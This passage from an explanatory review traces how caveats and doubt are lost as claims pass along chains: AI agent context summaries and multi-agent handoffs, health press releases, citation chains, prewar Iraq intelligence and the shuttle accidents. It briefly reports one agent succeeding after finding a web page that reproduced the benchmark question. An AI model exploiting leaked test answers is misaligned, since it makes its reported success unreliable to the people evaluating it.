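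The figure of 29 out of 35 warrants some caution. The failures came from only ten task scenarios, and one scenario produced nine of them. Counting each pattern once per scenario gives 15 out of 19, a similar share. Language models did the tracing, though two independent rounds agreed in every run on whether the failing action followed an entry. More seriously, Min and Chen did not trace successful runs in the same way. An agent that works from a list of next steps will usually carry out some entry on the list, so successful actions may follow entries just as often.

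In another of their cases, a bad entry did not always cause a failure. A user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to omit meditation, and in two of three runs the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no". In the third run, the agent read the same entry and still did the task correctly.

### When a guess becomes the answer

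CompAct-Bench classifies errors in more detail. Chen and colleagues chose 200 tasks in web search, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run of each task and had 12 models shorten its history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and could take no more actions than the original run had needed from that point. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12.

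GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the errors. The table shows the percentage of failed attempts whose summary contained each error, with separate figures for attempts that ended early, usually with a wrong answer, and attempts that ran out of actions.

| Error | Meaning | Ended early | Ran out of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | An important fact or piece of evidence is missing | 47.8 | 48.8 |
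| Factual distortion | A statement contradicts the history | 40.3 | 35.2 |
| Premature commitment | An open hypothesis appears as settled | 56.7 | 46.0 |
| Lost resolution | A settled question is missing or open again | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Progress or state loss | Finished or remaining work is wrong or missing | 55.2 | 44.6 |
| Constraint or goal distortion | A target or restriction is changed or lost | 25.4 | 24.3 |
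| Any of the six | | 92.5 | 85.8 |

Premature commitment is certainty inflation within an agent's own notes, and about half of the failed attempts began with it. It was more common in attempts that ended early, as one would expect if agents submit guesses that look like conclusions. But the percentages would fit a group of only 67 early failures, which is small enough that the 11-point gap could be due to chance. The link to behavior was also weak, since agents acted on an unverified hypothesis only 5.2 percentage points more often when the summary contained a premature commitment. Agents repeated finished work 18.2 points more often when the summary contained a critical omission, which is a clearer association. Chen and colleagues do not give error rates for successful attempts, so readers can't tell from the table which errors make failure more likely.

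In one search task, the agent had to name a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name. Its last search before the interruption found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, which began with such a merger in 1991. But "Emmanuel" is a Hebrew name, and in the original run the agent kept searching until it found the right school. One summarizing model put the Warrnambool college under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that read this summary submitted the wrong school after two actions.

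Other summaries mentioned the Hebrew name. Agents that read them kept searching, but most settled on another college that did not fit either, because it had formed from three schools. Recording the doubt prolonged the search without making the agents more careful about the next candidate. Only two of the 12 summaries led to the right answer, and in one of these the agent had found a web page that reproduced the test question.

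Too much doubt can also do harm. In another search, the agent had rejected an article because it had eight authors and the question required seven. All 12 summaries reported the mismatch. Three treated the article as ruled out and one only listed the discrepancy. The agents that read these four all succeeded. The other eight summaries left open whether the article was the right one. Of the agents that read them, three succeeded and five used up all 39 actions. A score that counted only facts would have rated the 12 summaries alike, although they differed in the evidence status they gave the mismatch. Chen and colleagues selected these cases because they illustrate a mechanism clearly, so they don't show how common it is.

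### Faithful copies of a false belief

CompAct-Bench does not count a statement as a factual distortion if the original agent believed it without verifying it and the summary repeats the belief faithfully. It also does not count confidence as premature commitment if the summary carries it over unchanged from the history.

This rule is useful because it separates the summarizing model's mistakes from those of the agent before it and, like the standard Peters and Chin-Yee used, does not require a judge to know the truth.

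The rule's weakness appears when several summaries follow one another. If the first contains a false belief and the next four copy it, all four copies are faithful, but the last reader is still wrong. Min and Chen's method has the same weakness because it accepts the previous summary as a source. The share of decisions and open tasks without a source fell from 54.9% in first summaries to 29.6% in third and later ones, partly because a guess in one summary can count as the source for the next.

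The school search also shows that the rule is hard to apply. The agent had put "gold rush town" into several searches, although the question doesn't mention a gold rush. All 12 summaries treated this assumption as part of the task, and nine of the agents that continued were drawn to the three-school college, which is in a gold-rush town. A search term may be only a hunch, so presenting it as a clue makes it seem better supported than it was. But someone who takes the term as the agent's belief could call the summaries faithful. The rule is reasonable for comparing summarizing models, but judging a whole chain also requires checking it against the original question and tool results.

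### Failures between agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven multi-agent systems and sorted their failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. According to notes on the paper's April 2025 version, misalignment between agents accounted for 37% of failures. In the October revision, which covers more than 1,600 traces, the six types in that group add up to about 32%.

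Much of that 32% has little to do with lost information. The largest type, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions. Other types include going ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), and withholding crucial information (only 0.85%).

The 0.85% figure is not the rate at which caveats disappear. None of the 14 types is a lost hedge or attribution, and Cemri and colleagues note that missing information can have several causes that look alike in a trace. If an agent drops a "may" and the next agent relies on the claim, an annotator might label this a wrong assumption or a failure to check. If the final answer is still right, there may be no failure to label. A language model assigned most of the labels, and the systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o.

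A case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that failures can be hard to classify. Agents working in sequence produced a confident probability, but the later agents had not checked whether the earlier agents' evidence was substantive. The paper classifies this as inadequate checking, but the result also gained more confidence than the evidence justified as it passed from agent to agent.

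### Signs from systems in use

Nearly all of these traces come from benchmarks, and some of the conditions were artificial. For instance, Min and Chen triggered compaction at about 4,000 tokens on AppWorld so that it would happen within each task, while current models can read hundreds of thousands of tokens. Their rates therefore can't be applied to agents in everyday use.

Developers of deployed systems have nevertheless taken precautions against the same confusion. Min and Chen report that Hermes, an open-source agent, puts a notice before every summary telling the model to treat the summary "as background reference, NOT as active instructions". This suggests that the developers had seen agents obey their own summaries, or expected them to, but it does not show whether or how often this happened.

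Jarmak describes a related fault in software from the author's own projects. A temporary failure to read some data caused the system to mark a whole job as closed, although nobody had done the work. A monitoring program relied on the same record and raised no alarm. The record treated reading the data and doing the work as one unit, so the failed read closed both, without any language model dropping a hedge. Jarmak concludes that separate entries would have kept the job marked as pending.

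## Field studies of exaggeration from research paper to news story

People also retell findings in chains. Researchers write a paper and an abstract, a press office issues a release, and journalists write stories from the release. Every version is public, so several research groups have compared the versions for hundreds of health studies. They found that much of the exaggeration enters before the findings reach a journalist.

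### From paper to press release

For *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 related news stories. They looked for advice more direct than any in the paper, causal claims stronger than the paper's when the data were only correlational, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations.

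The researchers rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. The claim that wine "is associated with" cancer ranks low, that it "might increase" cancer ranks higher, and that it "increases" cancer ranks highest. A press release counted as exaggerated if its title or first two sentences made a stronger claim than any in the paper's abstract or discussion. A second person coded about a quarter of the material, and the two coders agreed 91% of the time.

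Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) repeated the analysis with 534 releases from eight journals, including *The Lancet*, *Science* and *Nature*, in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) coded 348 releases from the original universities, dated 2014 and 2015, in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. The table gives the percentage of releases and news stories that contained exaggeration.

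| Releases from | Type of exaggeration | Releases | News, if the release exaggerated | News, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40 | 58 | 17 |
| Universities, 2011 | Causal claim | 33 | 81 | 18 |
| Universities, 2011 | Animals to humans | 36 | 86 | 10 |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23 | 46 | 25 |
| Journals, 2011 | Causal claim | 21 | 80 | 26 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51 | 49 | 60 |
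| Universities, 2014–15 | Causal claim | 27 | 82 | 16 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Animals to humans | 21 | 72 | 9 |

In all three samples, exaggerated causal claims were three to five times as common in the news when the press release was also exaggerated. The rates for universities in 2011 imply that 70% to 75% of the stories with exaggerated advice or causal claims came from press releases that were already exaggerated.

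The link for advice disappeared in the later sample, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice caused this. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the release warns against eating too much of it, that warning counts as exaggerated advice under the coding.

The measured rate of exaggerated causal claims also depends on the scale. Readers do not consistently rate "might increase" as a stronger claim than "linked to", so later work by the same group counted only changes to "can cause" or to an unqualified causal statement. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that this lowers the 2011 figure for university press releases from 33% to 19%.

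### Spin that begins in the abstract

These figures leave out any exaggeration in the paper itself, because the paper is the baseline. A press release that copied an exaggerated claim from the paper would count as accurate. In a 2020 study, Bratton and colleagues found causal claims in an estimated 40% of 168 papers that had only correlational data.

In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) examined 70 press releases about randomized trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, and found news stories about 41 of the trials. They searched the trials' abstracts, the releases and the news stories for spin, which they defined as reporting that emphasizes a treatment's benefit, whether or not anyone intended it. The most common form in abstracts was failing to acknowledge that the main result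 was not statistically significant. An abstract about drug X that gave the 4 mmHg without the interval would have this fault.

Spin appeared in 40% of the abstracts' conclusions and 47% of the releases. When the abstract's conclusion contained spin, 26 of 28 releases did too, compared with 7 of 42 when it did not. Of the 17 trials that had spin in the abstract and were covered in the news, 16 had that same spin in the release and the story. It made no difference whether a press officer wrote the release or whether a company paid for the trial.

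Spin also affected what readers concluded. Separate pairs of assessors judged each treatment from the paper alone or from the release alone. Those who read the papers considered 54% of the treatments beneficial, compared with 79% for those who read the releases. Assessors overestimated the treatment's benefit for 48% of releases with spin and 8% of those without.

Identifying spin takes judgment, and the two coders agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). They checked only the conclusion of each abstract, so some spin that seems to start in a press release may come from another part of the paper.

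### Certainty can fall as well as rise

In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired about 800 findings from papers with matching sentences from news stories or tweets. Annotators with a degree in a relevant field rated how certain each version sounded. The ratings differed in 60% of pairs. The retelling was more certain than the paper in 33%, so it must have been less certain in about 27%. It was also more general than the paper in 43% of the news pairs and 67% of the tweet pairs.

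The near balance between rises and falls may be partly due to noise. The annotators rated each sentence separately and agreed only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.20, so some pairs would receive different ratings even if nothing had changed. These errors would add to both the rises and the falls. Wührl and colleagues also left out retellings that were almost identical to the paper. Belem and colleagues found far fewer changes in side-by-side comparisons of news sentences from the same collection.

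In one pair, the claim became broader but less certain. The paper reported that fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight were correlated with dieting and unhealthy ways of controlling weight. The public version referred to parents and kids in general, and it replaced the correlation with a causal claim hedged with "could".

Comparing matched sentences also can't show which caveats a story left out. *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media* found that online stories usually got a study's conclusions right but often omitted its limitations, statistics and conflicts of interest. When a story's conclusions differed from the study's, the story always overstated the findings.

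### Does the release cause the exaggeration?

A strong correlation between exaggeration in press releases and in news stories does not prove that one causes the other. A press officer and a journalist might independently overstate a striking result in the same way. The journalist might also have read the paper or a separate release from the journal.

The same problem affects the evidence on news coverage. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But if press officers exaggerate mainly when a study is dull, exaggeration could increase coverage of those studies without making it higher than that of other studies. A Dutch study of 129 releases, which Bratton and colleagues describe in their 2019 paper, did find that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as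 likely to make the news (95% interval 1.02 to 2.04).

In the combined data from universities and journals, Sumner and colleagues found caveats in only 14% of press releases about correlational research. When a release had a caveat, 46% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when it had none. Releases with a caveat also made the news more often (63% against 47%), but press officers may have added caveats mainly to releases that were already likely to attract attention.

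Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this with a randomized trial. Nine British press offices sent them 312 health press releases before publication. The researchers randomly chose which changes to suggest for each release: matching the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, adding a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or only an irrelevant synonym. For a correlational study, a matching claim used words such as "may" or "linked", and the added sentence was a caveat. The press offices could reject any suggestion. Coders who did not know which suggestions each release had received then examined 2,257 news items.

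The table compares the news in two ways. One comparison keeps the random groups, while the other sorts releases by what they finally contained.

| Outcome | Suggestion made, or not | Feature in the final release, or not |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matches the evidence | 56% or 52% | 60% or 32% |
| Main news claim matches the evidence | 62% or 60% | 67% or 39% |
| News states whether the study can show cause | 15% or 10% | 20% or under 1% |
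| Release with a statement about cause gets coverage | 53% or 56% | 66% or 52% |

Only comparisons between the randomly assigned groups can establish cause, and those groups differed reliably only in their news headlines. The difference came from the releases with both suggestions, where 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% to 52% in the other three groups.

The trial was unlikely to find a much larger difference in news stories. Press offices had become more cautious even before they received suggestions, and they rejected about 40% of the proposed statements about cause. Such statements appeared in 40% of the releases in the groups that received that suggestion and 17% of the others. If a statement in the release raises the chance that a news story includes one from 1% to 20%, this 23-point gap should produce a difference of about four points in the news. The trial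 found a difference of five points, with a margin of error that included zero. This result is consistent with a real effect, but also with no effect.

The same dilution weakens the evidence that caveats do not reduce coverage. Releases in the groups with a suggested statement made the news three percentage points less often. If the statements caused this gap, each one would have lowered its release's chance of coverage by about 13 points. When releases are compared by their final content, those with a statement made the news more often, but in that comparison the press offices chose which releases got one.

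Bratton and colleagues describe an experiment that provides better evidence. Trainee journalists judged press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect which stories they selected. They most often cited the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience as their reasons. Together, these results make a large loss of attention unlikely, though working journalists might choose differently.

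### How citations turned a guess into a fact

A finding can keep changing as later papers cite it. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) followed one claim through 242 papers and 675 citations. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis.

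Four influential papers from a single laboratory had data supporting the claim, while six papers had data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibers. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to the ten papers.

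Greenberg identified several ways in which citation strengthened the claim:

- **Citation bias** means systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim.
- **Amplification** means supporting a claim with reviews and other papers that have no data on it. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all the chains of citations that supported the claim.
- **Citation diversion** means changing the meaning of a cited result. One study found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation.
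- **Citation transmutation** means turning a hypothesis into a fact just by citing it.
- **Dead-end citation** means citing a paper that does not address the claim at all.

Transmutation affected a related claim, that β amyloid accumulates before other signs of the disease appear. A 1995 review proposed this as a hypothesis. A later paper cited the review and called the idea likely. A successful grant application to the US National Institutes of Health then cited both papers and justified the proposed research by describing the accumulation as "an early event in the disease".

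Each step in this path cited a source, but a guess came to be presented as fact. A reader would have had to open the cited papers to discover that one offered only a hypothesis and the other relied on the first. A handoff between agents could fail in the same way even if it keeps a link to its source.

Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations in favor of the claim, but this figure exaggerates its support because one new review can extend thousands of existing chains without adding any evidence. The study covers a single claim and did not test whether it was true. The method also applies to other fields. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* maps citations for two claims about irrigation, one of them across 2,926 documents, and looks for chains that end in a document that either gives no source for the claim or does not contain it.

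### What carries over to chains of models

A journalist working from a press release, like an agent working from a summary, is unlikely to restore a caveat that the previous writer left out. In terms of the two-state model of hedging, journalists dropped an explicit statement about cause 80% of the time and added one less than 1% of the time. Journalists can call the researcher or read the paper, so an early loss may be even harder to reverse for an agent without access to the source. This is a good reason to check the first summary carefully, even though later ones can add new guesses.

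The findings on news coverage are less relevant to agents. Journalists choose among many press releases, but an orchestrator requests its subagent's report and normally reads it. A caveat takes up some space in that report but is unlikely to make the orchestrator ignore it. The caveat could still put the report at a disadvantage if the orchestrator has to choose between conflicting answers and favors the more confident one.

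People also have incentives to exaggerate that language models lack. Sumner and colleagues (2014) mainly blame competition and self-promotion among universities, combined with time pressure on journalists. The lower rates for journals fit this explanation, because journals probably compete less for coverage. A language model has no career or institution to promote, though it may have learned habits from text that people wrote under such pressures. In direct comparisons, most models still changed or broadened claims more often than the journalists and medical experts did.

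Press officers and editors can also change their habits in response to criticism, whereas a deployed model will keep the same tendencies until someone changes its training or instructions. In the first half of 2015, just after the 2014 paper appeared, 13% of university and *BMJ* releases about correlational research overstated a cause, compared with 28% a year earlier. Bratton and colleagues caution that this drop may be due to chance, since the 2011 rate for universities was 19%. Exaggeration from animals to humans also became less common after many universities agreed to be open about their animal research.

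## How organizations lose doubt between levels: theory and case reports

Findings also change as they rise through an organization, because managers usually see conclusions without the evidence behind them. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) use the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence.

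Suppose a sales office interviews 40 customers and sends head office only a forecast of next year's sales. Head office can compare the forecast with last year's sales, but it can't judge the interviews. It has to trust the sales office or reject the forecast, and will probably decide based on what it knows about how optimistic the office usually is. The sales office has gained influence because everyone who plans production now starts from its figure. In March and Simon's account, whoever turns the evidence into a conclusion gains this kind of influence, even if that person is quite junior.

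March and Simon thought uncertainty absorption helps organizations function. People can attend to only a few things at a time, so a company can't expect every planner to read every interview. It also needs its departments to act on the same assumptions. If purchasing and production each read the interviews, they might reach different forecasts and prepare for different numbers of machines. A single official forecast avoids this, even if everyone knows it is shaky. March and Simon also expected absorption to be greater and to happen earlier where the evidence is complex and the organization has no standard terms for it. A doubt that the reporting form has no place for is therefore likely to be lost at the first step.

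An early experiment supports part of the theory. In 1961 Cyert, March and Starbuck gave people the same figures and told some that they were estimating costs and others that they were estimating sales. The cost estimators gave higher numbers. An inference can depend on the role of the person who makes it, and a reader who sees only the number can't see that role.

But uncertainty absorption can preserve doubt. The summary "We expect to sell 900, but the customers disagreed widely" leaves out the interviews but keeps the doubt. It becomes more certain only if someone also drops the second half. Official inquiries into three well-known failures describe how this can happen.

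### An estimate built on earlier estimates

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, on Iraq's weapons programs. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), most of the estimate's major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

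The committee called one cause "layering", in which analysts built new assessments mainly on earlier ones without carrying forward the earlier uncertainties. For example, they treated the presence of a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely because of the truck, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. These suspected shipments then became the main basis for concluding that Iraq had resumed production and held as much as 500 metric tons of chemical agents. Readers of the estimate learned of these conclusions but not how much they depended on the truck.

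If a conclusion depends on three inferences in a row, and each is, say, 70% likely to be right if the ones before it are right, the whole chain has only about a 34% chance of being right. Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion is more likely to be wrong than right unless other evidence supports it.

The agencies wrote the estimate in less than three weeks, starting with wording from existing papers. The body of the estimate gave even odds that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons program, "although credible evidence is limited". The summary at the front included the odds but left out the warning. Two officials told the committee that the summary was short of space and that the body covered the point. A State Department analyst said that a policymaker who read only the summary would "absolutely" have been misled. Readers of the summary couldn't tell whether the even odds reflected strong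 evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence.

Three days later, the director of central intelligence published an unclassified version. The table compares some of its main judgments with those in the classified estimate.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological program | "We judge that" all key aspects are active | All key aspects are active |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tons, but "we have little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tons |
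| Small unmanned aircraft | Probably for biological weapons, with Air Force intelligence disagreeing | Probably for biological weapons, in the view of most analysts |
| Possible delivery of biological agents | By bombs, missiles, sprayers or covert operatives | The same, with "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" added |

The official in charge had told the drafter to avoid "we" because the paper might appear without a named author. He described this as a purely stylistic change, but removing the pronoun also removed the hedge. The impersonal style did not require this, since a 1998 paper on the same subject had almost no "we" and still used phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests". Hedges can also be lost this way when a language model makes an essay more impersonal.

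### Curveball

The claim that Iraq made biological agents in mobile facilities came mostly from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to let American officers do so. He spoke English and Arabic. The foreign service translated his answers into another European language, and Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon's human-intelligence service, translated them back into English. A presidential commission's *Case Study: Iraq* (2005) traces how American assessments that drew on his reports became more certain.

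| Date | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2000 | New information "suggests" that Iraq has expanded its biological program |
| December 2000 | One credible source "suggests" that Iraq has produced agents, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons, a judgment made with "high confidence" |

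Certainty inflation was only part of this, because new reports kept arriving. Defense HUMINT circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001, and three other people supplied one each. The Curveball reports did not corroborate one another, because they all came from one man. Defense HUMINT declared one of the other three sources a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and analysts kept using it.

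The estimate cited "multiple" sources and described Curveball as "credible". The presidential commission concluded that analysts apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, while an ordinary reader would have thought the analysts had reason to trust him. Nobody had properly checked who he was. Defense HUMINT considered itself a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts, who could judge whether the story was consistent but not whether he had the access he claimed.

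Some people did have doubts. The only American official who had met Curveball before the war noticed he had a bad hangover. In April 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a foreign official warned that Curveball might be making things up. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed other sources supported the claim. The caveat that so much depended on one man had not reached him, which made the new warning easier to ignore.

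At a CIA meeting in December 2002, an officer from that division argued against relying on Curveball, and a weapons analyst defended him. The executive assistant who had called the meeting relied on the analyst, whom he regarded as the "master" of the case. His draft memo for the deputy director began with the reasons for believing Curveball and mentioned the remaining questions further down. The analyst had helped draw the conclusion and then had the most say in how much doubt it deserved, which is the kind of influence March and Simon described. The deputy director later said he did not remember hearing about the division's doubts, and other memories of these events also conflict.

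The two inquiries dealt with hindsight differently. The Senate committee's staff tried to disregard what investigators had found in Iraq until they had compared the estimate with its sources. Their main finding is therefore about how faithful the estimate was to those sources, and it would hold even if investigators had found the weapons. The presidential commission already knew that the assessments were wrong when it began, and it called hindsight "an occupational hazard" for such inquiries. The warnings about Curveball stand out more now than they did at the time, when the foreign services that had voiced doubts still officially backed his reporting.

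### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

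Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a failure.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers disagreed widely among themselves, so management had no single agreed figure to misreport. Feynman suggested that managers may have been optimistic because they wanted to reassure the government and protect NASA's funding, or because they sincerely believed their figure, which would mean that they and their engineers had hardly communicated. His evidence shows that managers' and engineers' estimates differed, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

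The managers' figure may not have come from the engineers. NASA argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. NASA may have turned a goal into an estimate without anyone removing a hedge.

The O-rings provide a clearer example. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". The measurements were correct, but the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so officials had presented a warning as a safety margin.

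Feynman wrote after the accident, when the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was bound to look absurd, so the later record is a fairer test. Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 113 flights would have been less than one in a million. Two losses are too few to show whether the true risk per flight was closer to 1 in 50 or 1 in 100.

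### The bottom line of Columbia's slide

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers assessed the possible damage while Columbia was in orbit, but the shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the engineers' slides with a critique by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information.

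The slide's title began "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism", which a manager could easily take to mean that the real damage would be less than predicted. According to Tufte, "conservatism" referred only to the choice of test models. The last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. That made the foam about 640 times as large as the pieces used to calibrate the damage model, a ratio that later analysis revised to 400. Tufte suggested a title to the effect that the test data showed the models to be irrelevant.

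The engineers included this caveat but placed it at the bottom of six levels of headings and bullet points, below the statements that depended on it. A score that only counted caveats would have marked it as preserved. The engineers' briefing, already cut considerably to fit the schedule, took 40 minutes and became a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting. Other engineers had expressed concern in e-mails that never reached those managers.

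A better slide might not have saved the crew. According to an account published by Spaceflight Now, shuttle managers had shared their belief that the strike posed no safety issue before any analysis began. They also refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to try to prove a danger without the evidence they needed. The engineers may have explained the size difference in the talk that accompanied the slides, but people who received the slides by e-mail would not have heard it.

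The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw the slide as a symptom of wider problems, including schedule pressure, a weak safety organization and a habit of treating foam strikes as routine maintenance. The board also reported that an independent team had warned NASA in 1999 that the program's structure limited upward and downward communication.

The board tried to reconstruct how the foam strikes had looked to NASA at the time. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures, and the earlier shuttles had returned safely. Each safe landing seemed to confirm to the engineers that the foam was harmless. All three cases also became famous because they ended badly, so, like traces from failed agent runs, they can show how doubt gets lost but not how often losing it does harm.

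### Standard words and recorded dissent

Sherman Kent, who led the US Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, wanted intelligence reports to distinguish "what is certain knowledge and what is reasoned judgment". In a 1964 essay, he recalled a 1951 estimate that described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". The colleagues who had agreed on this phrase had meant odds ranging from 20% to 80%. Kent proposed giving such phrases fixed numerical meanings.

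The US agencies adopted a version of this idea in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007 and took its present form in 2015. It assigns a percentage range to each of seven degrees of likelihood. For instance, "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions and judgments.

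The directive tells analysts not to combine likelihood and confidence in one sentence. An analyst might write, "Drug X is likely to lower blood pressure. Confidence in this judgment is low, because it depends on one trial of 48 people." Dropping the second sentence, which describes the evidence, would leave the stated likelihood unchanged but make the judgment seem much better supported.

Fixed meanings for probability terms help only if readers see them. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Wintle and colleagues tested the directive's terms on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time when they had no guide, and 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the word. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up did not help much. This suggests that a definition should be written beside the claim and passed on with it.

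There is less evidence that such rules improve the judgments themselves. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit that used numerical probabilities. The forecasts were well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. But the study had no comparison group, so the analysts might have done as well without the numbers.

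The 2002 estimate on Iraq already used several of these remedies and shows their limits. It gave confidence levels, described sources and recorded dissent from the State Department, the Energy Department and Air Force intelligence. The label "high confidence" did not help when the claim depended mainly on a fabricator. The dissents were useful to people who read the classified version, but the public paper named none of the dissenting agencies and left out the Air Force's view. Officials told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that revealing a disagreement could have given Iraq a plausible cover story.

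More precise labels can still improve a document. The estimate listed 21 biological agents that Iraq had "researched", which suggested that all the research was for weapons. A month later, the CIA published a chart that rated Iraq's work on each agent as confirmed, probable or suspected, with separate ratings for research, production and use in weapons. The committee considered the chart a more accurate account of what the agencies knew.

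But people can also come to rely on a label instead of the evidence. After Challenger, NASA started calling familiar problems "in-family" so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention. It then classified foam strikes as in-family, although the shuttle's design did not allow for them. Machine-readable confidence labels could cause the same problem between agents if a later agent reads the label and stops checking the evidence.

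### How far the comparison with agents goes

An orchestrator is in a similar position to head office. It receives conclusions from subagents and can check whether they are consistent, but it can't judge evidence it hasn't seen. If two subagents rely on the same web page, their reports may look like independent confirmation. The orchestrator may also treat a claim as verified when a subagent has only passed it on, as Defense HUMINT passed on Curveball's reports without verifying them.

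Unlike an employee, a subagent has no career to protect and no fear of blame. At NASA, rank and schedule pressure discouraged engineers from taking their concerns to senior managers, so removing those pressures should remove one reason for silence. But officials cut the smallpox warning partly to save space and cut "we judge" for reasons of style, and neither inquiry into the Iraq estimate found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. Agents also have length limits and stylistic habits, so they can lose doubt in the same ways.

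Unlike most subagents, people remain after a handoff and can notice if their doubts are lost. The official who had met Curveball later read a draft of Secretary of State Colin Powell's United Nations speech on Iraq, saw how much it relied on Curveball, and sent a written warning the day before the speech. The warning did not reach Powell, but someone had remembered the original doubt and recognized the claim. A subagent usually stops running once it has reported, so it cannot check whether later messages present its tentative finding as fact.

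A stored record can partly make up for this. Agent systems can easily keep one and open it to every agent, whereas the CIA kept some of the doubts about Curveball from analysts at other agencies. But storage alone would not have prevented the errors about Iraq. Much of the evidence had survived, and in June 2003 the agencies gave the Senate committee about 15,000 pages of it. At roughly 500 tokens a page, that is 7.5 million tokens, more than seven times what a model with a 1,000,000-token window can read at once. An agent would have to choose which pages to open, and after reading a summary that cited "multiple sources", it would have little reason to look for the reports from Curveball.

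## Trials of sending confidence and evidence status along with a claim

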